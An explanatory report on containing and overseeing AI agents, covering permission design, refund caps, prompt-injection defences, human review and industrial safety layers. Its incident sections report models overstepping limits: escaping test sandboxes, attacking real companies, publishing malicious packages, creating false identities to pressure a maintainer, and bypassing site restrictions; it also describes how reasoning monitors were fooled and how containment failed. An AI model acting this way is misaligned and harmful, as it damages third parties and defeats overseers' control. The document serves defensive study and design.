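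Network limits control which other computers the agent can contact. A company can list forbidden addresses and allow the rest, or list permitted addresses and block the rest. Blocking by default is safer because omissions are easier to notice. If someone leaves a needed address off the permitted list, the agent fails to complete a task and somebody complains, whereas a gap in a list of forbidden addresses may go unnoticed until an agent uses it. Anthropic has set its computing clusters to block all outgoing traffic by default.

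Agents can bypass limits on individual tools. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes cases in which Claude used other websites to get around limits in its page-fetching tool.

### A refund agent

Suppose that an online shop uses an agent to answer complaints and pay refunds. The shop could give it these permissions:

| Job | What the agent may do | What it may not do |
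|---|---|---|
| Understand the complaint | Read the current conversation | Read other customers' messages |
| Check the purchase | Read the order under discussion | Change orders or see card numbers |
| Apply the rules | Read the refund policy | Edit the policy |
| Pay the refund | Refund an order once, up to its price, to the original payment method | Send money anywhere else |
| Reply | Write in the current conversation | Email other people |

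When a shop uses an AI model to discuss orders with customers, the shop's software should use the customer's login to determine which orders that customer may discuss. If the model made that decision, someone could persuade it to open another customer's order.

These permissions limit each refund but not the total. Suppose that 30,000 orders are still recent enough to refund, that each cost $60, and that nobody looks at the system between 7 p.m. and 7 a.m. In the worst case, something goes wrong in conversations about every order:

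| Limits on refunds | Largest possible loss overnight |
|---|---|
| No cap | 30,000 × $60 = $1,800,000 |
| 20 refunds an hour | 12 × 20 × $60 = $14,400 |
| 20 refunds an hour, and $5,000 in any 24 hours | $5,000 |

The last figure holds whatever the model writes, even if an attacker chooses every word, as long as every refund passes through the service that enforces the cap.

Small mistakes in setting up the shop's $5,000 daily cap can let the agent pay out more than that. If the shop runs ten copies of the agent and each keeps its own count, together they can pay out $50,000 a day. If the count resets at midnight, one agent can pay out $10,000 in a single night, half before midnight and half after.

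A cap also delays refunds to honest customers. If 200 people return a faulty product on the same day, they are owed $12,000, but the agent can pay only 83 of them before reaching the cap. The shop could set the cap a little above the refund total for its busiest normal day and let a manager raise it when there is a good reason.

The cap limits only the money paid in refunds. The agent could still refuse refunds to people who deserve them, or promise something the shop has to honour. It could also get stuck in a loop and run up a large computing bill, so the shop needs separate limits on the number of steps and the model spending for each task.

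### Undoing and stopping actions

The shop can reduce its losses further by making actions reversible. For example, it could hold each refund for a few hours before releasing the money and keep deleted records for 30 days. A delay helps only if someone or something checks the action before the delay ends. Some actions, such as sending a message or revealing private data, cannot be undone, so the shop may want a person to approve them first.

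An emergency stop should cancel the agent's access as well as end the conversation, because a program that the agent started may keep running. It should also work without the agent's cooperation, because the model may not obey a message asking it to stop.

### Text that tries to give orders

Prompt injection is hard to prevent because a language model receives its instructions and the material it works on as the same kind of input. If a shop's agent reads the refund policy and a customer's complaint, nothing in the model guarantees that it will treat only the policy as an instruction. The damage can be greatest when one agent reads material from strangers, can access private data and can send messages to the outside world.

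One remedy is to choose the actions before the agent reads anything untrusted. Debenedetti, Shumailov and colleagues (2025) built a system of this kind, called CaMeL, in *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design*. Suppose a user asks it to send the latest sales report to the address in Maria's email:

1. One model sees the user's request but not the email. It writes a short program that finds the email, extracts an address and sends the report to it.
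2. A second model reads the email and extracts the address. It has no tools, so an instruction hidden in the email cannot make it do anything except return the wrong text.
3. Ordinary software runs the program and keeps track of where each piece of data came from.
4. Before each action, the software checks the data against rules set in advance. One rule might be that sales reports may go only to company addresses.

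An attacker who controls the email cannot add a step that deletes files, because the program was complete before either model read the email. The attacker could supply a false address, but the rule would block any address outside the company.

An agent using the CaMeL defence completed 77% of AgentDojo, a set of simulated office, banking and travel tasks, compared with 84% for an agent without it. But CaMeL guaranteed that untrusted text could not change the agent's planned actions or make it send data where the rules forbade it.

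The guarantee doesn't cover the accuracy of the untrusted text, so a false sales figure in an email can still end up in a summary. The method also depends on someone writing good rules, and it is poorly suited to open-ended requests like "do whatever this email asks", where the untrusted text is supposed to choose the actions. The refund agent has a similar problem because it has to consider the complaint when deciding whether to pay. CaMeL could stop a complaint from opening another customer's order, but the shop would still need its cap because a customer who lied about a broken lamp might get $60.

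Developers also train models to ignore injected instructions, which requires much less work from deployers. In November 2025, Anthropic reported an attack success rate of about 1% for Claude Opus 4.5 working in a web browser with the company's safeguards, and said this was still a meaningful risk. The figure is not directly comparable to CaMeL's results, because the tests were different and the 1% is a measured rate rather than a guarantee.

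A model's measured resistance to prompt injection can also disappear when attackers adapt. In *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025), Nasr, Carlini and colleagues tested 12 published defences against jailbreaks and prompt injections, including some that trained the model to resist. In the original evaluations, attacks on most of these defences had success rates near zero. Attacks that the researchers tailored to each defence succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of them. A resistant model can reduce the number of incidents, but deployers should set permissions and caps on the assumption that some injections will work.

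### Tests that reached real systems

In 2026 several organisations found that agents had acted outside their tests. On 21 July, OpenAI disclosed that its models had used a previously unknown software flaw to escape an isolated test environment and then entered the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. In response, Anthropic searched its own records for similar cases.

Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes what the company found in 141,006 test runs. In these capture-the-flag exercises, a model has to break into a fictional company's computers and retrieve a hidden piece of information. The instructions told Claude that it had no internet access, but the machines were online because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular, which built the tests.

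Anthropic reported a fourth incident in September:

| Model | What happened | How it ended |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | It published a malicious package in a public software library. Fifteen real systems installed it, and the model used a login from one of them to enter a security company's database. | The library's own security systems removed the package after about an hour. |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | In four runs, it attacked a real company with the same name as the fictional target and reached a database with several hundred rows of customer or business data. | It recognised in every run that the company was real, but never stopped for that reason. |
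| An internal research model | It scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application. | It stopped when it concluded that the target was real. |
| An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 | It broke into outside systems after failing to abort its task. | Anthropic found the case months later. |

Neither of the first two affected organisations that Anthropic managed to reach had noticed the intrusion. Anthropic had missed the fourth case in July because its search covered only runs in which it believed Claude could have got online. It then scanned about 481 million records, had Claude review 9.2 million of them, and found nothing else as serious.

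The models were running without the classifiers that normally block cyberattacks, because the tests were meant to measure what the models could do. According to Anthropic, the classifiers on Fable 5 would have blocked the three incidents it studied in depth. Anthropic admitted that it had largely relied on a single layer of defence, the network boundary, which was open.

In July, Anthropic thought that Claude had reasonably taken the real systems for part of the exercise. By September, it had concluded that the models had been reckless and had interpreted evidence in ways that let them continue. Even the research model's decision to stop may have been luck, since it usually carried on when Anthropic reran it from points in the same record. But Anthropic believes that none of the incidents would have happened if the environments had been isolated as intended.

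The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) had a similar incident with a different cause. It had deliberately given agents internet access so they could download tools as a human attacker would. AISI's *Incident Report* covers 122 runs of seven models on a hacking exercise. In ten of the runs, agents took 19 actions against real people or organisations. Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took two. In the worst case, Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a public software project and created false identities to pressure the project's maintainer into accepting it.

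The maintainer refused the code, and AISI found no resulting harm. The behaviour began on 25 July, but the exercise had no live monitoring, and AISI's security team did not notice the unusual outgoing data until 28 July. It then shut down all the runs within an hour. One agent had left public instructions that later agents found and used, so the runs were less separate than they appeared.

### Telling the model that its target was real

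If Mythos 5 had attacked the maintainer only because it mistook them for a simulation, better information should have stopped it. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's Behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) tested this at AISI by replaying the incident offline.

Agents on long tasks periodically replace their full history with a summary to stay within the amount of text they can process. The researchers took the summary from just before the attack and added up to 16 pieces of information suggesting or stating that the maintainer was a real person with no connection to the exercise. They then let the model continue while another AI system simulated the responses the model would have received.

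The attack rate did not fall, and with all 16 additions Mythos 5 continued the attack in every run the researchers observed. Yet when asked directly, the model increasingly answered that an attack would be out of scope and would harm a real person. Adding a section headed "DO NOT ATTACK" worked much better than adding facts about the target, but the model still attacked in 3 of 25 runs (12%), so the ban is weak protection for third parties.

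Anthropic got a slightly different result when it reran its own Mythos 5 incident. Stronger hints that the systems were real had little effect, but the model stopped attacking when the evidence was unambiguous. Opus 4.7 was more responsive and attacked much less often when Anthropic added clues that nobody had authorised the attack.

Järviniemi and colleagues also tested eight models in 100 simulated scenarios to see whether the behaviour was common. Mythos 5 tried to deliver malicious code to an outside target in 60% of runs, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra in 32%, Opus 4.8 in 8% and GPT-5.6 Sol in 7%. The rate was 1% or less for Opus 5, Mythos 5.1, Opus 5.5 and GPT-5.5.

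The low rates for newer Claude models may overstate their improvement, because those models more often suspected that their behaviour was being tested. GPT-6 Astra's rate is also hard to interpret, because in 89% of its runs it correctly stated that the responses it was getting were fabricated.

The models' reasons for not attacking are useful to anyone designing an environment. Opus 5 and several other models mostly reasoned that an attack would be harmful or outside the task. Mythos 5, Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 mostly cited practical obstacles, such as being unable to create an account. GPT-5.5 never delivered an attack in these tests, but it might in an environment with fewer obstacles.

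### Repairing the environments

Anthropic paused its cybersecurity tests and added protections. By default, a test should now have no internet access, and someone must verify this before each one. A classifier monitors for attempts to escape the sandbox or unexpected internet access. If it detects either, it blocks the action before the software carries it out, ends the task and alerts a person. The company also asks its testing partners to have the model try to escape the sandbox under close supervision before the real test.

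Testers must now confirm that an exercise can be solved, because in several incidents the model had no legitimate way to finish. They must also write boundaries as instructions, such as "You should not access the internet", rather than as statements of fact, such as "You do not have internet access". If the machine turns out to be online, the instruction still applies, but the statement is false and may lead the model to conclude that whatever it reaches is simulated.

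Anthropic found that its new live monitors reliably caught the behaviour seen in the incidents. A different set of monitors, which read the models' written reasoning afterwards, would have missed the Mythos 5 incident. The model had argued that its environment was simulated, and the monitor accepted this, whereas a network block applies regardless of the model's reasoning.

The clean-up took months, and in October Anthropic reported further cases in which Claude had acted on real websites, some of them run by US government agencies. For example, Claude had submitted a sensitive form when it should not have and had worked around restrictions to reach data behind a fee. Anthropic described the impact as minimal, but it also cut live web access for its internal evaluations (Southern, 2026, *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests*).

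AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) reports that the institute paused its riskiest tests, then resumed most of its work around 1 October after tightening internet controls, adding monitoring during tests and redesigning its evaluations. Internet access was once standard in its hacking tests but now has to be justified each time.

OpenAI had a second containment failure after announcing repairs. In August, SecurityWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls Model Security With Sandboxing, 30-Minute Alerts, and Training Pauses* described stricter isolation and continuous monitoring at the company. On 20 September, an internal research model escaped a restricted training environment through a gap in its network filtering, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026). Monitoring flagged the problem within 15 minutes,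 but the automatic shutdown failed. Forkast's *OpenAI Paused RL Training After a Model Found the Internet* (2026) reported that the model kept running for another two and a half hours.

OpenAI paused training of its most capable models and rebuilt the environment. Its paper *Securing our frontier model training environment* explains that the company moved training and evaluation of these models to an offline environment, where its strongest models look for ways out. The weaknesses they found included escapes from hardened virtual machines, new routes to the internet and ways for supposedly isolated tasks to communicate. A company is much better off finding these weaknesses in its own tests, but the results also show how hard it is to seal an environment against a capable model.

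In November, OpenAI summarised its new arrangements in *Managing frontier AI risk*. 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026) reports that OpenAI trains its models without live internet access, and that a job stops automatically if monitoring detects that a model has reached the internet. OpenAI's *Control Room* describes the central system of the same name, which can stop any job on the company's research computers and halts a model's output within 35 seconds of a decision to intervene. Output also stops if the system itself breaks down, so a failure like the one in September should end the job instead of letting it continue.

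The 35 seconds start when a person or an automated system decides to stop the job. If monitoring again took 15 minutes to raise the alarm, the model would already have been online for about 15 minutes by then. That is far less than in September, but an agent can do a lot in that time. A stop limits how long an agent can act, so it works best together with limits on what the agent can do.

### Checking that a boundary exists

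The people responsible for Anthropic's tests believed the machines were offline and told the model so in its instructions. A boundary protects only if it is configured the way its owners think it is. When two companies share responsibility for an environment, each may assume the other has taken it offline.

A test from inside the environment is better evidence of isolation than a diagram or a contract. Before each run, a simple program can try to reach an outside address and block the agent from starting if the connection succeeds. The check has to continue during the run because someone may change a setting. The automatic shutdown at University Hospital Bonn is a safeguard of this kind.

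A check like this would probably have exposed the open connection in Anthropic's tests, but it would not have found the unknown flaw that OpenAI's models used to reach Hugging Face, so developers also have strong models search for ways out. For most deployers, though, the basic check takes little effort and catches simple mistakes. The shop can test its refund cap in the same way, by requesting refunds on dummy orders until the service rejects one.

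## Checking outputs before anyone relies on them

Permissions limit what an agent can do, but they don't make its answers correct. The shop's refund agent could stay within every limit and still give a customer the wrong deadline for returning a lamp. Malfunctions like this include inventing a fact, getting a sum wrong, and giving advice that suits most people but not the person asking.

Deployers have three main ways to catch such errors before anyone acts on them. Software can compare the answer with rules or records, the system can decline to answer when it is likely to be wrong, or a person can review the answer.

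### Comparing answers with rules and records

Automatic validation works best when an answer contains something that software can look up or recalculate. For example, a hospital that uses an AI assistant to draft prescriptions could require it to fill in separate fields for the drug, the dose and the number of days. Ordinary software would then calculate the total amount, compare the dose with the safe range for the patient's weight, and search the patient's recorded allergies for the drug. If any check failed, the software would send the draft to a pharmacist with the reason.

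These checks depend on the rules and records they use. If nobody recorded a penicillin allergy, the software will pass a prescription for penicillin. It will also pass a safe dose of a drug that treats the wrong disease.

This kind of check has a simple use in law. *Gemini 4 Carbon Hits 4.2% Hallucination Rate* (Voss, 2026) reports that by June 2026 a public tracker had identified 1,598 US court cases involving AI-fabricated citations, up from about 200 a year earlier. One court sanctioned lawyers more than $110,000 for submitting 15 nonexistent cases and eight fabricated quotations. A program could have caught all 23 fabrications by searching a legal database for each case and then searching the case for each quotation. Those searches would not have shown whether a real case supported the lawyers' argument.

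Prose is harder to validate because fixed rules cannot reliably compare one passage with another. About two-thirds of the unsupported claims in Stanford's ChatEHR summaries contradicted the patient's record, so the evidence needed to catch them was available. But a deployer would need a second model to check the summaries against the records, and that model would also make mistakes.

### Declining to answer

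A system can also abstain, which means passing a case to a person instead of answering it. To decide when to do this, the deployer needs a confidence score for each answer and a threshold below which the system stays silent. Two figures describe the result:

coverage = cases answered / all cases

error among answered cases = wrong answers / cases answered

Suppose that an insurer's assistant receives 1,000 questions. It would answer 500 of them with high confidence and get 10 wrong, 300 with medium confidence and get 30 wrong, and 200 with low confidence and get 80 wrong. The insurer can choose where to set the threshold:

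| The system answers | Cases answered | Wrong answers | Coverage | Error among answered cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everything | 1,000 | 120 | 100% | 12% |
| Medium and high confidence | 800 | 40 | 80% | 5% |
| High confidence only | 500 | 10 | 50% | 2% |

A stricter threshold lowers both coverage and error. The first tightening is clearly worthwhile because staff take on 200 questions and prevent 80 wrong answers. The next adds 300 questions to their workload but prevents only 30 more wrong answers, so it makes sense only if the errors have serious consequences or staff have time to spare.

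The method works only if wrong answers tend to get low scores. If the scores were unrelated to accuracy, a stricter threshold would send more work to staff and leave the error rate at 12%. The insurer can check whether the scores track accuracy by running the system on old questions whose correct answers it already has.

### How often leading models guess

Some models decline far more readily than others, even before a deployer adds a threshold. Jackson, Keating and colleagues (2025), in *AA-Omniscience*, introduced a test of 6,000 factual questions on 42 topics. Their firm, Artificial Analysis, compares AI models, and in October 2026 it updated the test by removing questions that had become too easy. Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* defines the hallucination rate as follows:

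hallucination rate = wrong answers / (wrong answers + partial answers + questions not attempted)

A rate of 50% therefore means that in half of the cases where the model failed to give a correct answer, it gave a wrong one, not that half of all its answers were wrong. Voss's headline figure of 4.2% is easy to misread in the same way.

In October, Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026) put the rate at 50% for both Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, 11% for Google's Gemini 4 Carbon and 4% for its Gemini 4 Argon. In November, Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) reported 59% for GPT-6.2 Astra and 55% for the cheaper GPT-6.2 Sol. GPT-6.2 Astra still gave more correct answers than any other model except Claude Fable 5.2, so a model that knows a great deal can still guess often when it doesn't know the answer.

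The published scores allow a rough estimate of coverage and error. Artificial Analysis also gives each model a net score, which is roughly the percentage of correct answers minus the percentage of wrong ones. Fable 5.2 answered 79% correctly and had a net score of 67, so it must have answered about 12% wrongly. The table applies the same arithmetic to four models and treats partial answers as unanswered:

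| Model | Correct, of 100 questions | Wrong, of 100 questions | Coverage | Error among answered questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Argon | 48 | 2 | 50% | 4% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 58 | 5 | 63% | 7% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 65 | 17 | 83% | 21% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 79 | 12 | 91% | 13% |

The best choice depends on how much harm a wrong answer does. Compared with Argon, Fable 5.2 gives about 31 more correct answers per hundred questions and 10 more wrong ones. If an unanswered question does no harm, Argon is the better choice whenever a wrong answer does more than about three times as much harm as a correct answer does good. This is probably the case for a telephone line that tells patients what dose to take. A researcher who looks up every answer anyway would be better off with Fable.

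A deployer should still test the models on its own task. The benchmark measures factual recall across many subjects, so it is a poor guide to how an assistant like Scout, which searches records first, will perform. Settings also affect the rate, which for Carbon was about 4% at medium effort and 11% at high effort. A newer version can also guess more often than the one it replaces. GPT-6.2 Astra guessed 59% of the time, compared with 50% for GPT-6 Astra.

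### Whether doctors catch the errors

Hospitals often rely on a doctor to catch whatever the other checks miss. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* tested this safeguard in Pakistan in the summer of 2025. The 44 doctors had completed 20 hours of training in AI, including how to evaluate its answers critically. Each had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o. For half the doctors, the researchers deliberately put errors into three of the six recommendations.

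Doctors who received the flawed recommendations scored 73.3% for diagnostic reasoning, compared with 84.9% for the others. After statistical adjustment, the difference was 14 percentage points. Consulting the AI was optional, and about 70% of participants in each group did so, according to NEJM Clinician. The scores also include the three cases with sound advice, so the loss on the flawed cases was probably about twice as large.

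Every doctor in that trial had access to AI, so the trial cannot show whether flawed advice is worse than none. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review of AI in medical education, describes a simulated study of 223 health professionals which suggests that it is. Correct advice made an accurate decision far more likely, but wrong advice made the professionals less accurate than they were without AI.

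Experienced reviewers catch more AI errors than inexperienced ones, but they still miss many. The review *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions that they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build trust, and 12 of the remaining 40 were wrong. Inexperienced radiologists rated 79.7% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was correct, but only 19.8% when it was wrong. For very experienced radiologists, the figures were 82.3% and 45.5%. The suggestions were simulated, and few hospitals would keep a product that was wrong 30% of the time, so these figures do not predict error rates in practice. However, they show that specialists can accept a wrong answer even when they examine the evidence themselves.

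Reviewers may not notice when an incorrect AI output misleads them. In *Pediatric Autism Diagnosis Accuracy and Confidence*, clinicians made the right diagnosis 62.5% of the time when the AI suggested it and 40% of the time when the AI was wrong. Their confidence was unrelated to whether the AI was right, so asking reviewers how sure they are is a poor way to decide which cases need another look.

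People can also trust a system too little. *Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare* found reports of over-reliance or related biases in 10 of the 57 studies it reviewed, but other studies described clinicians dismissing alerts or losing trust after seeing a few errors. A reviewer who rejects good advice can make the result worse. *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning* (Goh, Gallo and colleagues, 2024) tested 50 doctors, some of whom had access to a model that is now several generations old. Doctors with the model scored 76% and those without it scored 74%, while the model alone scored 16 points higher than the doctors without it, according to *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI*.

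Evidence from real clinics is less alarming but also less direct. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* compared notes from specialists who had a chatbot's help with notes from specialists who did not. An automated classifier could barely tell the two sets apart, which suggests that the doctors were not copying the chatbot's assessments. But the trial included no planted errors, so it does not show how many the doctors would have caught.

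### Helping reviewers look in the right place

General warnings that an AI can make mistakes have a limited effect. In an experiment with about 200 people, *Warning people about the risk of AI error* found that 93% of those who received a warning later reported noticing errors, compared with 81.6% of those who did not. The two groups' estimates of how often the AI was wrong did not differ significantly. A person can also notice that some of the advice is wrong without identifying which advice. *Responsible Use of Artificial Intelligence Tools in Imaging Reporting* describes research on chest X-rays in which clinicians followed incorrect advice even after hearing that the system was unreliable.

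A warning about a particular case seems more useful than a general one. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* reports a trial in which 72 doctors diagnosed six cases with optional recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1. Three of the recommendations contained serious errors. Half the doctors also saw ChatGPT's benchmark accuracy and, for each case, a score with a red, amber or green light. The score was the average of ratings that three models from different families gave the recommendation. Doctors who saw these signals scored 7.6 percentage points higher than those who didn't, though the plausible range is 1.4 to 13.9 points.

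The method resembles abstention, except that the system still shows the doubtful answer and labels it as such. Explanations of the AI's reasoning have been less effective. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* notes that they do not consistently reduce over-reliance and can increase trust in a wrong answer. It also notes that people defer more when an answer is harder to verify. That is a good reason for Scout to link each claim to its source, though the links help only if doctors open them.

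### Losing the skill to check

A reviewer needs enough skill to recognise a mistake, and regular use of AI might weaken that skill. To measure this, researchers have to test people without the AI after they have used it for a while. A 2025 study by Budzyń and colleagues did so with 19 experienced doctors in Poland who perform colonoscopies, which check the bowel for growths that can become cancerous. Before their clinics introduced AI, the doctors found such growths in 28.4% of colonoscopies. Afterwards, they found them in 22.4% of the colonoscopies they did without AI.

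The researchers did not assign patients at random, so differences in patients or workload may explain part of the fall. If doctors did lose skill, the loss matters most when the AI is unavailable or wrong. Hospitals could have doctors do some cases unaided, both to maintain their skill and to measure whether it is declining.

### Approving an agent's commands

People who review an agent's actions have to make many small decisions in quick succession. Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, traditionally asked its user before running a command or changing a file. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* says that this leads to approval fatigue, in which people stop paying close attention to what they approve. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* reports that users approve 97% of these requests.

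Most of the commands are probably safe, so a high approval rate does not prove carelessness. Anthropic therefore gave paid testers dangerous commands to review. According to the software company Hyrax, the testers blocked 143 of 1,053 dangerous commands (13.6%), while an automated classifier blocked 937 of them (89%). The testers blocked about 17% early in a session but only about 5% after 50 or more requests, while the classifier's rate stayed level.

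Anthropic has a commercial interest in interrupting its customers less, and it made the classifier the default for individuals and teams in August 2026. But Unless' *Approval is not oversight* (2026) points out that the company also published an embarrassing figure about its own product. The classifier still missed 116 dangerous commands, so an agent running under it also needs tight permissions.

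People did better in a browser game by the programmer Alex Wauters, in which players had to approve or deny an agent's commands under time pressure. In *Humans missed 1 in 3 threats approving AI agent commands*, Wauters (2026) analysed 409,000 decisions. The average player caught about two-thirds of the threats, and 7% of players approved everything. Only 20.8% caught every threat while blocking no more than a fifth of the safe commands. About a third of the commands were threats, and the players knew it was a test. Threats are rare at work, so people are likely to pay less attention there.

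People may review an agent's work more carefully if they are asked for approval less often. Hyrax notes that Claude Code's users reject 39% of the plans the agent proposes before starting work, and infers that they read plans carefully. Some of those rejections must be matters of taste, since a plan gives people more to disagree with than a single command does. Even so, one decision about a plan is easier to take seriously than 50 decisions about its steps.

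### Agents that review each other

If human reviewers tire, a deployer might have other agents review the outputs. Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning AI Teams*, tested whether that works. In one task, agents built software to decide which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The software was supposed to catch at least 95% of cases and cost no more than $1,000 per patient on average. Catching 27 of the 28 test cases would cost at least $1,445 per patient, so no software could meet both goals and the agents had to decide how much safety to give up.

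The researchers compared a single agent with a team of nine, made up of a manager and eight programmers all running on the same model. They typically ran each arrangement about 30 times. With Mythos Preview, the share of sepsis cases detected was 59 percentage points lower for the team's software than for the single agent's. The gap was 36 points with Opus 4.7, and 5 points or less with two older or smaller models. On another task, recommending news without spreading misinformation, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap of the five models, at 3 points. A deployer therefore cannot predict how a team will behave from tests of a single agent, or from the same team's results on other work.

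Mutual critique did not reliably close the gap. The researchers tried dedicated reviewers, programmers who reviewed each other, and review by the manager, each with ordinary instructions and then with instructions to focus on safety. A group chat sometimes helped a little. The most reliable remedy was to have the manager write safety requirements for the whole system and to make one programmer the safety lead, with authority to change any file. Even this closed only part of the gap for Opus 4.6 on the news task.

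The explanation appears to be diffusion of responsibility, in which each member of a group leaves a problem to somebody else. Agents assigned one module often never ran the finished software, and some that saw it fail treated the failure as outside their job. On the sepsis task, differences in whether anyone tested the whole system, noticed harm and tried to fix it accounted for 84% of the gap between the team and the single agent. The link was much weaker on the news task. Srinivasan and colleagues tested only Claude models, so teams built on other companies' models may behave differently.

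### When review only assigns blame

The safety lead could examine the whole system and change whatever was wrong with it. Human reviewers need the same opportunity, but many don't get it. For example, a doctor who must sign 400 AI-drafted letters in an eight-hour shift has 72 seconds for each. If checking a letter against the patient's record takes four minutes, the doctor cannot check them all. Signing unchecked letters protects nobody, but it lets the hospital blame the doctor when a letter turns out to be wrong.

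If automatic checks and a confidence threshold leave only 60 letters for review, the doctor has eight minutes for each and more reason to expect mistakes. The hospital must also accept delays when the doctor rejects a letter, because a reviewer who gets into trouble for slowing things down will soon start approving letters regardless of mistakes.

A deployer can measure how well its reviewers catch errors by planting known errors in a sample of the outputs they check, then removing any they miss before the output reaches a patient. If reviewers catch only 8 of 50, the organisation should not rely on human review as its main defence. It should question the review process before blaming the reviewers, since Anthropic's testers caught an even smaller share of the dangerous commands.

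### Approval for a stated use

Regulators also limit medical AI before any doctor sees its output. In the United States, a company that sells software for diagnosis or treatment generally needs permission from the Food and Drug Administration. In its application, the company states the product's intended use, such as helping radiologists find possible strokes on adults' head scans, and must provide evidence that supports that use. The company cannot market the software for children, or as a replacement for the radiologist, without further review.

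Approval restricts the seller more than the user, because doctors may generally use an approved device in ways the approval does not cover. A hospital that wants a firm limit has to enforce it itself, for instance by setting the software to reject scans from patients under 18. A general-purpose chatbot can go without approval if its developer does not offer it for medical use, even though doctors may use it for much the same work. The veterans' hospitals had this problem with their chat tools.

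Monitoring after release can reveal faults that earlier tests missed. In 2021, Wong and colleagues published an evaluation of a statistical model from the records company Epic that hundreds of US hospitals were using to warn of sepsis. At the University of Michigan's hospital, the model missed about two-thirds of the patients who developed sepsis, although it raised alerts for 18% of all patients. Epic had reported considerably better performance.

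Wong's team found the problem by comparing the alerts with what later happened to every patient. The veterans' hospitals relied on staff to report problems, and inspectors found no mention of AI in those reports. Staff can report only the errors they notice, and the trials suggest that doctors overlook many of the errors in AI advice.

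## How industrial plants and utilities contain automated systems

Chemical plants, refineries and power stations also rely on people to catch the mistakes of automated systems, but their engineers assume that those people will sometimes fail. They therefore add further protections, at least one of which usually works without any human decision. Engineers had been limiting the damage from faulty operational technology (OT), the computers and controllers that run physical processes, for decades before anyone thought of connecting it to a language model.

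### Layers around a controller

Suppose that a controller heats a sealed vessel of chemicals, and that too much heat could burst it. The plant could respond to rising pressure like this:

| Pressure | Response |
|---|---|
| Up to 8 bar | The controller adjusts the heater |
| 10 bar | An alarm sounds and the operator turns down the heat |
| 12 bar | A separate safety system shuts off the heater |
| 14 bar | A relief valve opens and lets out the pressure |

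Engineers call the automatic shutdown at 12 bar a trip. The safety system reads its own pressure sensor and acts at a fixed limit, regardless of the controller's commands. HSE, Britain's workplace safety regulator, says that a trip should not normally reset itself, so a person has to restart the process. An interlock acts earlier, by blocking a command that could create a hazard. For example, it might prevent anyone from switching on the heater while the vessel is empty. Like the shop's refund cap, it restricts an action regardless of the reasoning behind it.

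The relief valve needs no software. A spring holds it shut until the pressure is high enough to push it open, so a fault in the plant's computers cannot keep it closed. HSE prefers simple technology like this to complex technology.

A failsafe is a mechanism that puts a process into a safe state when something fails. Shutting off a heater is an easy one because it only requires removing power. Some processes stay dangerous after a shutdown and need emergency cooling or a chemical that stops the reaction. These measures depend on pumps, water and electricity, which can also fail.

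The layers also have to be independent of the controller and of each other. If the controller and the safety system share a pressure sensor that is stuck at 7 bar, neither will detect a rise in pressure. HSE expects plants to consider shared power supplies, cable routes and maintenance staff as well as shared computers. It also tells sites to check that the separation exists. In *Overfill of vapour recovery units*, which concerns equipment that captures fuel vapours, HSE asks sites to identify which safety functions run inside the ordinary control system or depend on it. Sites have to compare the physical equipment with the drawings, since the two may differ.

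### Multiplying the layers

Engineers use layers-of-protection analysis to estimate how often an accident will get past every layer of protection. They take one chain of events, estimate how often it begins, and multiply that frequency by the probability that each layer fails.

Suppose that the controller overheats the vessel once in 10 years, the operator fails to respond to the alarm 1 time in 10, and the safety system fails 1 time in 200. Leaving out the relief valve for now, the result is:

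0.1 × 0.1 × 0.005 = 0.00005 accidents a year

That is one accident in 20,000 years for a single vessel. A country with 2,000 such vessels should expect one about every ten years. The result changes a great deal with the assumptions:

| Assumption | Accidents a year | Average time between accidents |
|---|---|---|
| As above | 0.00005 | 20,000 years |
| The operator fails only 1 time in 100 | 0.000005 | 200,000 years |
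| The fault in the controller also silences the alarm | 0.0005 | 2,000 years |
| The controller overheats the vessel every year | 0.0005 | 2,000 years |
| The controller overheats the vessel every year and silences the alarm | 0.005 | 200 years |

Adding a relief valve that fails 1 time in 40 would increase the original 20,000 years to 800,000. Such a figure is not trustworthy until someone has checked for a shared cause of failure, such as a maintenance error that affects several layers.

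Plants have made this mistake. After an overfilled tank led to an explosion at the Buncefield fuel depot in England in 2005, investigators recommended that fuel sites assess their protections systematically. HSE's *A review of Layers of Protection Analysis (LOPA) analyses of overfill* examines the analyses that followed. The reviewers questioned some of the data and found that sites were inconsistent in how they handled cases where the initial fault also affected a protective layer.

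### What counts as a reliable operator

The UK Health and Safety Executive's typical figure for operator failure in a well-designed system is 1 time in 10. The regulator accepts 1 in 100 only if the plant has taken exceptional care over alarms, instructions and training, and keeps checking that they work.

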